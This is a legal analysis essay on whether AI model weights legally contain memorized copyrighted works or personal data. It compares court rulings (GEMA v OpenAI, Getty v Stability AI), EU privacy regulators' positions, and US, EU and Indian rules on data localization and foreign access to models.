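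The location of the weights would have mattered even if Getty had won this point. People in the UK could download Stable Diffusion's weights or use the model through a website that ran on servers abroad. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) suggests that only the downloads could count as imports, so Stability AI could presumably have continued to offer the website. Keeping weights abroad could protect a company from a British copyright claim but put it in breach of a ban on foreign storage.

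### The appeals and the Advocate General's opinion

None of the three rulings is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case was still pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich in August 2026. Suno's deadline to appeal had not passed when The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported on the case on 7 September.

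Getty's appeal went to the Court of Appeal in the week of 10 November 2026. The judge had given permission to appeal because no British court had considered what "infringing copy" means for AI models, and the answer may also affect other software. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that if Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy because its developer trained it abroad on protected works without permission. As with the Federal Trade Commission's orders to destroy models, nobody would have to show that the model had memorized the works.

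The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle this question for EU member states, but it may not do so soon. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complains about Google's use of its news articles in the Gemini chatbot. In an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court to declare the questions about training inadmissible, because there is no indication that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles and because training is not an "online use" of them. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun their deliberations (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

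In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar discusses the training questions anyway, including the status of "the trained model in itself" and whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. He warns that his views on such hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. He generally holds that training involves acts of reproduction, but that the mining exception normally permits them. This is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's remark that the exception covers no training on protected works as long as memorization is unavoidable. The two positions could still be compatible if the exception allows training in general but not a model that retains whole works.

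The Munich court refused to refer the OpenAI case to the Court of Justice, partly because it expected *Like Company* to clarify the law. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar's advice, it can decide *Like Company* without ruling on whether a model is a copy. The OpenAI case might then need its own referral.

### Whether a copy must be easy to extract

American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. Legal scholars disagree on how this definition applies to a model that reproduces a work only some of the time.

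A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor, argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025) that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. By their definition, a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct from it, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the work. The weights are fixed on a disk, and a computer can reproduce the work from them, so the file meets the statutory definition of a copy. They conclude that the copying happens during training, and that a prompt that extracts the text only reveals an existing copy. By the same logic, a safeguard that blocks the text does not remove the copy. They reject the comparison of a model to a video recorder, which can copy any film but contains none when it leaves the factory.

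One objection is that "by any means" has no obvious limit. A long enough prompt can contain so much of a text that the model has little left to supply, and with enough attempts even a very improbable passage will eventually appear. Another objection is that American courts can order infringing copies destroyed, so a few memorized poems could put at risk a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. That is a reason for courts to choose a remedy with restraint, but it does not show that the poems are absent from the weights.

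Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a narrower, functional approach, which would treat a model as containing a work only if extracting it is straightforward. Cooper also co-wrote the earlier article, which applies the statutory definition to memorization. In the later one, he and Lemley predict what judges will do with works that a model may or may not output, a question on which they find the statute and past cases largely unhelpful. They consider the likely result unsatisfying as policy and propose changes to the law. Lemley previously represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

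The functional test usefully excludes texts that no ordinary person could extract from a model. But it doesn't specify for whom extraction must be straightforward. If OpenAI removed the safeguard behind GPT-4.1's refusal to recite a Harry Potter novel, extraction might become easy even though the weights had not changed. Under a functional test, a provider could therefore change whether a model counts as a copy by adding or removing a filter.

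The test is also inconclusive for Suno's version of "Atemlos", since 176 attempts are tedious for a person but easy for a program. The Munich court considered how simple the prompts were and did not set a maximum number of attempts for finding that the model contains a copy. Its approach falls between the two academic positions.

Under a law against storage abroad, the relevant person is whoever holds the weights. That person can easily do much more with the model than a member of the public using a chatbot, so the functional test would come close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition.

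### How far the rulings conflict

Commentators disagree about how much the Munich and London rulings conflict. The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter, writes that the Suno ruling directly contradicted the one in *Getty*. Taylor Wessing considers the courts' approaches comparable and attributes the different outcomes to the evidence. The table compares the three cases.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno | Getty v Stability AI |
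|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Six compositions | Photographs |
| Evidence of memorization | Lyrics returned in answer to simple prompts | Recognisable songs after 4 to 176 attempts | None for the photographs in the case |
| Did the model contain copies? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law on the model | Right of reproduction | Right of reproduction | Secondary infringement |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Under appeal | Appeal possible in September | Under appeal |

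Taylor Wessing's reading is better on most points. Both courts look for a copy inside the model, and neither requires it to be in a particular format or medium. Mrs Justice Smith's test is whether the weights have ever contained a copy. She could have found that they had if Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce one of Getty's photographs almost exactly. The Munich court likewise accepted that a model can learn from a work without memorizing it.

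The two courts still describe weights differently. Mrs Justice Smith wrote that Stable Diffusion's weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). OpenAI described its models in nearly the same way, and the Munich court held that this description made no legal difference. A British court that took her sentence as true of all models would reject a claim like GEMA's even if the model recited the work, but it would not have to if it limited her sentence to the evidence before her.

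American cases also show how much depends on the evidence. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Richard Kadrey and other authors sued over the use of their books to train Llama models. Their expert could not get any model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the books, and the judge found that nobody could use Llama to read them. He considered the extraction results only as evidence of harm to the market for the books and did not discuss whether the weights were copies. Cooper and colleagues later tested Llama 3.1 70B and got very different results for *Harry Potter* and Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, so a court could find that a model contains a copy of one novel and not of another.

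### The copyright tests applied to payment data

Suppose the Indian payment company's American provider has fine-tuned a model on customer disputes. An auditor who has the original files asks the model 176 times for the 12-digit account number of the customer in Pune and gets the right number once. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the number is stored in the United States. Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument would lead to the same result. Under Lemley and Cooper's test, the answer would depend on whether 176 attempts are too many.

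The 12-digit account number would be stronger evidence of memorization than one of Suno's songs. If all 12 digits were random, the chance of guessing the number at least once in 176 attempts would be about one in 5.7 billion. Real account numbers follow patterns, such as branch codes, which make a lucky guess more likely, but the auditor could test for this with the account numbers of customers whose data was not in the model's training data.

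Copyright tests can also miss data that a localization law covers. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts, so in *Like Company* Szpunar advises that a chatbot may repeat the facts in a news article if it does not reuse the article's form of expression. Suppose the model can no longer reproduce the text of the customer's complaint but can still output, in different words, that the customer disputed a payment of 18,400 rupees to an electronics shop. It has not copied the complaint in the copyright sense, but it still contains the amount and purpose of the payment, and the amount is payment data under RBI's definition.

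The burden of proof also differs. GEMA and Getty had to prove their claims, and Getty lost partly because it had no evidence that the model had memorized its photographs. India's audit requirement puts the burden on the operator. If the operator has no evidence either way about what a foreign model has memorized, RBI can ask it to explain why it considers itself compliant without first producing an account number extracted from the model.

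## Do privacy regulators treat a model as stored personal data?

European privacy regulators disagree about whether a model stores personal data. In July 2024, the data protection authority in Hamburg argued that language models store none. Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that some models do. Storage counts as processing under the GDPR, so a company that merely keeps a model on a disk must comply with the regulation for that file, but only if the model contains personal data.

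The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a regulator considers all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators therefore disagree about whether a model's weights relate to particular people, and about how much effort someone is reasonably likely to put into extracting data.

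### Hamburg's argument about tokens

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), starts with how a model handles the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied). Software splits the name into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in unrelated words. The model has learned only that, in some contexts, "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", as in "Mühe" (effort), and it has no entry for "Mia Müller". The authority regards the learned pattern as a fact about the German language rather than about a person.

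The Court of Justice of the European Union has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. HmbBfDI argues that tokens and the learned relationships between them have no such targeted link, and that it therefore doesn't matter how easily someone could extract the training text.

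HmbBfDI also argues that extraction takes too much effort to count as a means of identification. Under the Court's case law, such a means is irrelevant if it is illegal or requires disproportionate time, cost and labour. Attackers need expertise, and they can confirm that an answer is genuine only by comparing it with training data, which is rarely public. One research team put the cost of an attack at $200, but according to HmbBfDI this covered only the 25 million queries, not the researchers' time or the nine terabytes of text they used for checking.

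Several practical consequences follow from Hamburg's view:

- A company can keep a model on its own server without the GDPR applying to the file.
- People can demand access to, or correction or erasure of, what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not what is in the model.
- A company that uses another developer's model is not responsible if that developer trained it unlawfully.

The argument about tokens is weak, because it would also apply to a text file. No single letter in a phone book relates to anyone, but the order of the letters does, and a model can encode the order of text well enough to reproduce whole novels. The argument about effort is stronger, since extracting data from some models is very hard. But the difficulty varies by model, so the argument cannot support a conclusion about all of them.

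### Denmark's comparison with a statistical report

The Danish authority had already taken a similar view in October 2023. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and totals. Kammeradvokaten's *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataansvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025), a memo by the Danish government's legal adviser, describes how the authority applied this view in January 2024. Sønderborg municipality wanted to publish a language model from a project to find names, identity numbers and other confidential details in files. Staff could then remove those details before releasing the files. The model's training text came from municipal websites and included officials' names, addresses and phone numbers.

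The authority decided that data protection law did not, in principle, cover publication of the model, but warned that attackers might be able to identify people in the training data. It said that if the municipality learned of such attacks, it should secure the model or take it offline.

The comparison suits a table of averages better than a chatbot. As Nolte and colleagues point out, someone can give a language model a person's name and get personal data back, which is impossible with a statistical report. Kammeradvokaten concluded that courts would most likely rule that the models behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that Danish state bodies wanted to use, contain personal data. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, also differs in emphasis from Hamburg, which had described everything a model produces as newly created. When it opened a consultation on AI models in July 2025,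 BfDI (2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

### The EDPB's two conditions

The Irish authority asked for a common European position, and the EDPB adopted one in December 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) first deals with models designed to give out personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it. Such models are never anonymous. Regulators have to assess other models case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

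- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model;
- someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether intentionally or not.

The EDPB rejects the argument about tokens. It considers that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, and that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. Information does not have to be accurate to count as personal data.

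The effort an attacker is reasonably likely to make depends on the cost, the available technology, what else the attacker knows and who can reach the model. A model that anyone can download has to withstand more attacks than one that only a few employees use. But regulators should also consider what people who were never supposed to have access could do with the weights themselves. An output filter can therefore help meet the condition on queries, but not the one on direct extraction.

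The company has to prove that its model is anonymous. If a regulator cannot confirm this from the company's documentation, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any records. The EDPB does not give a numerical threshold for an "insignificant" likelihood of extracting personal data.

### How a developer would test a model

The French authority turned these conditions into a procedure in CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A developer starts by looking for signs that a model may have memorized personal data:

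- the training data contain names, addresses, voices or photographs of faces;
- some records are rare or appear more than once;
- the model is large compared with its training data, or fits those data too closely;
- the developer fine-tuned it on personal data;
- training did not include a safeguard such as differential privacy;
- the model generates text or other content similar to its training data;
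- researchers have successfully attacked similar models.

One sign can be enough to require testing, and a model that shows none of them is not necessarily anonymous. A model that never produces text can still reveal information about rare records. CNIL gives the example of a network that recognises household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data had a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes, which reveals that they were in the data.

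The developer then attacks its own model, starting with the easiest methods. These include asking the model to repeat training text, testing whether a given record was in the training data, and trying to reconstruct records. In another of CNIL's examples, a hospital replaces patients' names with codes in its medical reports, then uses the reports to fine-tune a model trained on public text. Simple questions extract personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that data from the reports is as easy to extract as data from the public text, or it can test this with more difficult attacks. The result affects which safeguards it needs, since a leaked diagnosis does more harm than a name copied from a public website.

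A failed attack is evidence only about that kind of attack, and the strength of the evidence depends on the number of attempts. If a model reveals a customer's account number in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A developer with the weights and the training data can instead calculate directly how likely the model is to output the correct number.

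Testing for every person in the training data is also difficult. If a bank tests 1,000 randomly chosen customers out of 10 million and extracts nothing, the same test could still extract data on up to about 0.3% of customers, or 30,000 people, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

A developer whose model is not anonymous can build it into a system that blocks direct access to the weights, restricts who can use it and alters its answers. If attacks on the whole system then fail, CNIL accepts that using the system may fall outside the GDPR. The model itself is still not anonymous, so this helps the developer's customers more than it helps whoever holds the weights.

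### The case that models are personal data

Nolte and colleagues go further than the EDPB in practice, because they think very few language models trained on personal data could pass its test. They compare a model's weights to data in which a company has replaced names with codes. Such data remain personal because someone with additional information can turn the codes back into names.

They also edited a model with 6 billion weights so that it gave the surname of the president of the United States as "Macron" instead of "Trump". Its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same, which suggests that the edit changed one specific fact. But when they reworded the question about the president, the model still answered "Trump". The experiment supports their claim that weights can hold facts about individuals, and also shows how hard it is to remove such a fact. It is weaker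 evidence about private people, since a president's name appears in very many documents, while a bank customer's complaint may appear in only one.

Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, compares a model's weights to encrypted information and the prompts that extract training data to keys. Hacker considers the weights personal data if someone is reasonably likely to use such a key, even by accident, and thinks many current models meet this condition. Hamburg had rejected the comparison because encryption is fully reversible, whereas no key restores all of a model's training data. That is true of the training data as a whole, but a person who wants her own record erased is concerned only with whether someone can recover that record.

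Hacker sees the same problem in the copyright rulings on song lyrics and photographs, where protected content may also be embedded in weights that nobody can cleanly separate. He suggests that copyright law could allow memorization and make companies pay authors when a model's output draws on their works. For personal data, he instead wants legislators to decide what is permitted, because people cannot easily sell licences to it. He would count a model as a copy of a work if a typical user can extract the work with reasonable effort, whereas data protection law considers the means anyone, including the developer, is reasonably likely to use.

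### One correct answer in a thousand

Suppose a German bank fine-tunes a model on customers' letters. When asked for Mia Müller's account number, the model gives the correct one in one of every 1,000 attempts and a wrong one otherwise. Someone would need 693 attempts to have an even chance of getting the correct number. Those attempts would cost about half a cent at $200 per 25 million queries.

| Position | Does the model contain her personal data? | Do the 693 attempts matter? |
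|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, on tokens | No | No |
| Hamburg, on effort | Probably not, if an attacker cannot check the answers | Yes |
| Denmark | In principle no, though a successful attack may be a data breach | No |
| EDPB and France | Probably yes | Yes |
| Nolte and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but they set a low bar for identification |
| Hacker | Yes, if someone is reasonably likely to try | Yes |

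Hamburg's argument about tokens leads to the same conclusion even if the model reveals the number every time, which is hard to accept. Its argument about effort raises a real difficulty, because an outsider would have hundreds of candidate numbers and might not know which is correct. But international account numbers contain two check digits, and a random wrong number passes that check only about once in 97 tries. If the wrong answers are random, about seven of 693 would pass. The bank has the letters, so it doesn't have to guess.

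The EDPB's approach handles this case best, provided that regulators consider all the attempts someone might reasonably make. If each query has a 0.1% chance of producing the account number, a program can easily make the 693 queries needed for an even chance of success. If the chance were one in a billion, that would take 693 million queries and cost about $5,500, which few people would pay for one account number. The model would also be only ten times as likely to produce the number as a random ten-digit guess. A useful test would therefore compare a model with the best guess possible without it, as researchers do when they measure memorization.

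California has settled part of the question by statute. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's privacy act so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. This rules out Hamburg's argument about tokens. Müller's number would probably count as personal information, since the model can output it, but the act does not set a limit on how many attempts that may take.

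### Data that are personal for one holder but not another

The Court of Justice changed the debate on 4 September 2025 with its ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, but Deloitte had no access to the list linking the codes to people. The Court ruled that whether such data are personal data depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. The comments were still personal data for the Board, which had the list. The Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data also depended on whether the Board could identify them when it collected the data, not on whether Deloitte could.

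Under this approach, the same weights could be personal data for one company and not for another. A data centre that stores an encrypted copy of the bank's model but doesn't have the key probably holds no personal data. A shop that uses the model through a well-tested filter might not process Müller's data either. The company that runs the model can query it without the filter, and may also have the letters if it trained the model. For that company, the weights are personal data if her number is recoverable by reasonable means.

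A ban on storage abroad mainly concerns the foreign company that has the weights, so the ruling does little to help that company. The ruling could help with encrypted backups if only someone in the home country has the key.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. Under the proposed definition of personal data, information would not be personal for a company merely because someone else can identify the person it describes. The Commission also proposed confirming that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, one of the legal grounds for processing personal data without consent.

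Another proposal directly addresses memorization of sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Companies would have to try to keep such data out of AI training and remove any they found. As Hacker reports, Recital 33 would make an exception if removing memorized data required "reengineering the AI system or AI model". The company would instead have to protect the data from disclosure and from use in the model's answers. Hacker thinks that letting companies suppress data without deleting them would displace people's rights to erasure and correction.

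He also points out that a company could have permission to use sensitive data for training but no clear permission to keep the resulting model. He wants the law to cover the existence of such models explicitly, with safeguards, and only in sectors where AI is especially useful to society.

On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on their negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added wording on replacing names with codes. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that they accepted the idea of naming AI development and operation in the GDPR as a possible legitimate interest. The campaign group noyb calls the result "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026).

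None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the governments and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's camps were still far apart in early October. Even if the change on legitimate interest passes, it would give companies a legal basis for processing personal data in a model but would not establish which models contain such data.

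Courts have also been more willing to permit training than to decide what a trained model contains. In a 2025 summary judgment, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne held that Meta's interest in training AI outweighed the interests of the people whose data it used. Hacker strongly criticises the ruling, especially its treatment of sensitive data.

### Duties of a company that holds the weights

If a model counts as personal data, the company that controls it has duties even while nobody is using it. Those duties also apply to copies of the model, and the rules on transfers apply if a copy leaves the EU.

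| Duty | What it means for the weights |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | The company needs a ground that the GDPR recognises for keeping, copying or running the model |
| Access | It must tell people which of their data it holds, which may require searching the model with prompts |
| Security | It must protect the weights from theft and the model from extraction |
| Breaches | It must notify the regulator within 72 hours if an extraction is likely to put people at risk |
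| Storage limitation | It may keep identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires |
| Erasure | It must delete a person's data if the legal conditions are met |

Access requests would be awkward to answer. Nolte and colleagues suggest that companies ask people which prompts to try, and tell them that no search can find everything in a model and that some answers may be invented. Fines for the most serious GDPR violations can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

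The EDPB also expects a company that uses someone else's model to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law. Kammeradvokaten found no decisions showing how thorough this check must be, and advised Danish state bodies to have a plan for giving up Copilot within a reasonable time.

Storage limitation applies even if nobody complains. Suppose the bank deletes customers' letters after five years because it no longer needs them. If its model can still reproduce Müller's letter in the sixth year, the bank needs a reason to keep that information longer. It also needs a reason to keep saved checkpoints and retired versions of the model that can reproduce the letter, which companies might otherwise keep indefinitely. The GDPR sets no fixed time limit, so the bank could argue that it still needs the model to answer customers.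 It would have a much harder time justifying an old checkpoint it no longer uses.

Müller could ask for her data to be erased if, for example, the bank had trained on her letter unlawfully. A filter that blocks her account number would not erase it from the weights, and unlearning may leave traces. The EDPB accepts that regulators can order a company to delete the entire training dataset, the model or both if it cannot delete just part of the dataset. Regulators must consider whether the order is proportionate and whether retraining would be enough. CNIL likewise says it may require a company to retrain or remove a model after a serious incident. Destroying a large model for one customer would probably be disproportionate, but retraining a small fine-tuned model might not be.

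The EDPB is more lenient if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous. In that case, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, even if the training was unlawful. Regulators can still penalise the training. The US Federal Trade Commission's orders to destroy models, by contrast, did not depend on what the models had memorized.

A model that passes the EDPB's test could still break India's rule on payment data. The GDPR covers only data about people, but the Reserve Bank of India's definition of payment data also includes the account details of a company that receives a payment. If a model in Dublin could reproduce the account number of an Indian electronics company but no customer's details, it could be anonymous under the GDPR and still hold payment data outside India.

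## Does giving foreigners access to a model count as sending the data abroad?

The data in a model can cross a border in two ways. Someone can copy the weights to a computer abroad, or people abroad can query the model while the weights stay at home. A ban on foreign storage covers only the first. Suppose the Indian payment company gives up its American provider, trains its fraud model in Mumbai and keeps every copy there. It then sells access to a company in Singapore, whose staff can get Indian customers' account numbers by asking the model for them. The Indian company is still following RBI's instruction to store payment data only in India, at least until someone in Singapore saves an answer.

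The United States, the EU and China restrict some kinds of foreign access to data, as well as copies held abroad. The American rule includes an example about a chatbot.

### The US rule on bulk data

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a regulation that took effect on 8 April 2025, is meant to keep Americans' data away from six "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The department fears that their governments could use the data for espionage and blackmail. The rule restricts dealings with those governments and with "covered persons", such as companies headquartered in one of the six countries, foreign companies at least half owned by those governments or other covered persons, and people who live mainly in one of the six countries.

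The rule generally applies only to data in bulk. For health or financial data, bulk means data on more than 10,000 Americans. The threshold is 1,000 for biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and 100 for genetic data. The department counts all dealings between the same two parties over 12 months toward these thresholds.

The US rule bars companies from selling bulk data to a covered person or licensing access to it, which it calls data brokerage. A company may still hire a covered person as a supplier if it follows government security requirements, unless the work involves bulk genetic data. An American hospital could therefore store patients' records with a Chinese cloud company if, for example, encryption kept the cloud company from reading them. India's rule is almost the reverse, because it restricts where data are stored even if nobody there can read them.

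The rule defines access broadly, to include the "ability to obtain, read, copy, decrypt" data. During the consultation, someone asked the department to distinguish between exporting data and letting researchers analyse them on a protected system. The department refused, because it regards access and export as the same thing where national security is concerned. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, had objected that the draft definitions were too broad. The final version covers only access by countries of concern and covered persons, so it does not cover, for instance, an American company's access to data that a Chinese company already holds.

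### The chatbot example

In the department's example, a US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot in the United States on bulk data about Americans. The chatbot can reproduce the health data it was trained on, although disclosing data is not its main purpose. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The department concludes that this is prohibited data brokerage, even though the subscription licence does not explicitly provide access to the data.

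That conclusion depends on five facts:

- the chatbot can disclose the data in response to a prompt;
- the data exceed the bulk threshold;
- the subsidiary knows, or should know, that subscribers can obtain them;
- the parent is a covered person;
- the subsidiary licenses access commercially.

The department asks only whether a subscriber could get the data out of the model. The answer doesn't depend on whether the weights contain a copy of the records, the question that has divided courts and privacy regulators. The department also sets no limit on the number of attempts, so a program that needs several hundred prompts to obtain a record still has the ability to obtain it.

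A second example involves copying the model itself. An American online gambling company trains an algorithm on bulk personal identifiers to find impulsive users for advertising, and the algorithm may reveal the raw data. A US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern licenses the algorithm and shares it with its parent so that the parent can extract the identifiers. The rule generally doesn't restrict deals between two American companies, but the department treats passing the algorithm to the parent as prohibited evasion.

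Under the rule's terms, its examples are informational and do not change the meaning of the text, so a court could read the definition of access more narrowly than the department does.

### Changing the facts

Suppose the subsidiary has a parent company in Shanghai and trained its chatbot on the health records of 2 million Americans. The table changes one fact at a time.

| Change | Result | Reason |
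|---|---|---|
| The chatbot cannot disclose any patient's data | Allowed | The parent has no access to the data |
| The records cover 9,000 patients and contain no genetic or biometric data | Allowed | The threshold for health data is 10,000 people |
| The subsidiary removes patients' names before training | Still prohibited | Anonymised data count towards the threshold |
| The contract forbids the parent to extract records | Still prohibited | Contract terms cannot legalise brokerage with a covered person |
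| The only subscriber is a Canadian company that is not a covered person | Allowed on conditions | The contract must bar resale to covered persons, and the subsidiary must report known or suspected violations |
| The only subscriber is an American company | Generally allowed | The rule does not cover purely domestic deals |

Partial memorization is harder to judge. The chatbot in the department's example can disclose the bulk data, but real models usually memorize only a small fraction of their training data. If this one can disclose the records of only 400 patients, the parent arguably has no access to bulk data. The department might reply that the training set was in bulk and that nobody can be sure only 400 patients' records are recoverable. With 2 million patients, the chatbot would exceed the threshold if it could disclose the records of more than 0.5% of them. Extraction tests give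 only a lower limit on how many patients' records it could disclose.

An output filter might also change the result, because subscribers could not obtain patients' records if it blocked them whatever the prompt. However, the rule determines access without regard to the effect of "any security requirements". That phrase refers to the government's requirements for dealings such as supplier contracts, so it may not apply to a chatbot's filter, but a cautious company would not rely on that. A filter would not help if the subsidiary gave its parent the weights, because the parent could run the model without it.

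The subsidiary could also claim that it did not know about the memorization. When deciding what a company should have known, the department considers the company's sophistication and the scale and sensitivity of the data. An AI developer that trained on 2 million health records would have trouble convincing the department that it did not know. An American cloud company that only hosted the chatbot, without knowing what data it was trained on, would generally not be liable.

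The rule leaves a larger gap because it requires a commercial deal. In the department's example, an American researcher who shares bulk genetic data with a co-author in a country of concern is not engaged in data brokerage if neither pays the other or provides anything else of value in return. A developer that publishes a model's weights for free might therefore fall outside the rule, even though anyone in Shanghai could download them. The department could still argue that the developer expected something valuable in return, such as customers for a paid service, or that it published the weights to evade the rule.

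### Guidance and enforcement

The department gave companies 90 days to adapt. Until 8 July 2025, it did not prioritise civil enforcement against those making a good-faith effort to comply (Orrick, *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program*, 2025).

The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of frequently asked questions, lists the maximum civil penalty as $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations can lead to a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Whistleblowers may receive a reward if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

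The department says little there about AI models, but it does say in one answer that the rule does not cover inferences on their own. Hotel payments are financial data, for instance, but the conclusion that a customer is interested in business travel is not. It would therefore be legal to license a model that has learned to draw such conclusions but cannot reveal the payments. American companies can ask for an advisory opinion about a specific deal, or for a licence to carry out a prohibited one, though the department presumes it will refuse the licence.

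No penalty under the rule appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it is unclear how much evidence of memorization the department would need. The rule was still in the federal regulations in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*. Private plaintiffs have started to invoke it. *Bulk Sensitive Data Rule*, a blog post by the law firm The Lyon Firm, lists *Baker v. Index Exchange*, a case about online advertising, among the recent lawsuits.

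### Weights and queries under the GDPR

The GDPR's transfer rules apply to every country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), even if the transfer involves only one person's data. They permit transfers that have a legal basis, such as standard contractual clauses. They apply to weights only if the model contains personal data. Suppose a German bank's model does, because it can reveal Mia Müller's account number.

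If the bank sends the weights to a software company in India, that meets all three of the EDPB's conditions for a transfer. Running the model on the bank's own server in India is not a transfer, because no other organisation receives the weights. JD Supra's *Updated EU data transfers guidance* notes that the EDPB still expects safeguards in such cases. The bank would have to consider, for example, whether Indian authorities could seize the server.

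The weights can also stay in Frankfurt while the Indian company queries them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021* treat remote access as a transfer, so the bank transfers Müller's number if it lets the Indian company use a model that can reveal it. A filter that reliably blocked her data could prevent the transfer, since the French regulator accepts that using a well-protected system may fall outside the GDPR.

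The result may differ again if the user is a private individual. Someone in Tokyo who asks the bank's chatbot a question out of curiosity probably does not count as an organisation that handles personal data in the EDPB's sense, so Müller's number could appear on a screen in Japan without a transfer having taken place in the legal sense.

The law is less clear when a developer publishes weights for anyone to download. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a Swedish church volunteer had not transferred data abroad by putting her colleagues' details on a web page, even though people all over the world could read them. The Court reasoned that otherwise the special rules on transfers would apply to all personal data put online.

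If the same reasoning applies to models, a developer in Paris could publish weights on a European server without making a transfer. But the EDPB's conditions suggest that this would be a transfer, because the developer makes the file available to foreign companies. *Lindqvist* concerned an individual's web page under an earlier directive, and a court might reach a different result for a company that distributes a model. Either way, the developer still needs a legal basis for disclosing the data, and it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

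### DeepSeek and data that users send themselves

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers a chatbot app in German. The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores* reports that the company has no branch in the EU but is subject to the GDPR because it targets users in Germany. The app collects what users type, their chat histories, the files they upload and their locations.

The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) concluded that DeepSeek was illegally transferring personal data to China. On 6 May 2025, the commissioner asked the company to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop the transfers or meet the legal requirements for them. On 27 June, after DeepSeek did not comply, the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content. Three other German state authorities joined in, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner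 issued a notice to Apple and Google*.

However, the EDPB's definition of a transfer requires an exporter. When someone in Berlin types a question into the app, it goes straight to DeepSeek with no exporter in between, like the address the customer in Rome typed into a foreign shop's website. On that reading, DeepSeek, in China, collects the data directly from the user, and no transfer occurs until it passes the data on.

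The charge fits better if DeepSeek then gives the data to another Chinese company, such as one that runs its servers, because DeepSeek would be the exporter. JD Supra's *EDPB adopts draft guidelines* explains that a company outside the EU must also follow the transfer rules if the GDPR covers its processing. But the legality of the transfer would then depend on whether DeepSeek rents or owns its servers, which makes little difference to a user worried about the Chinese government.

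Other parts of the GDPR, such as those on security and legal grounds for processing, apply to DeepSeek even without a transfer. They may suit the problem better because they cover what the company does with data after collecting it, for example if it trains its next model on users' chats.

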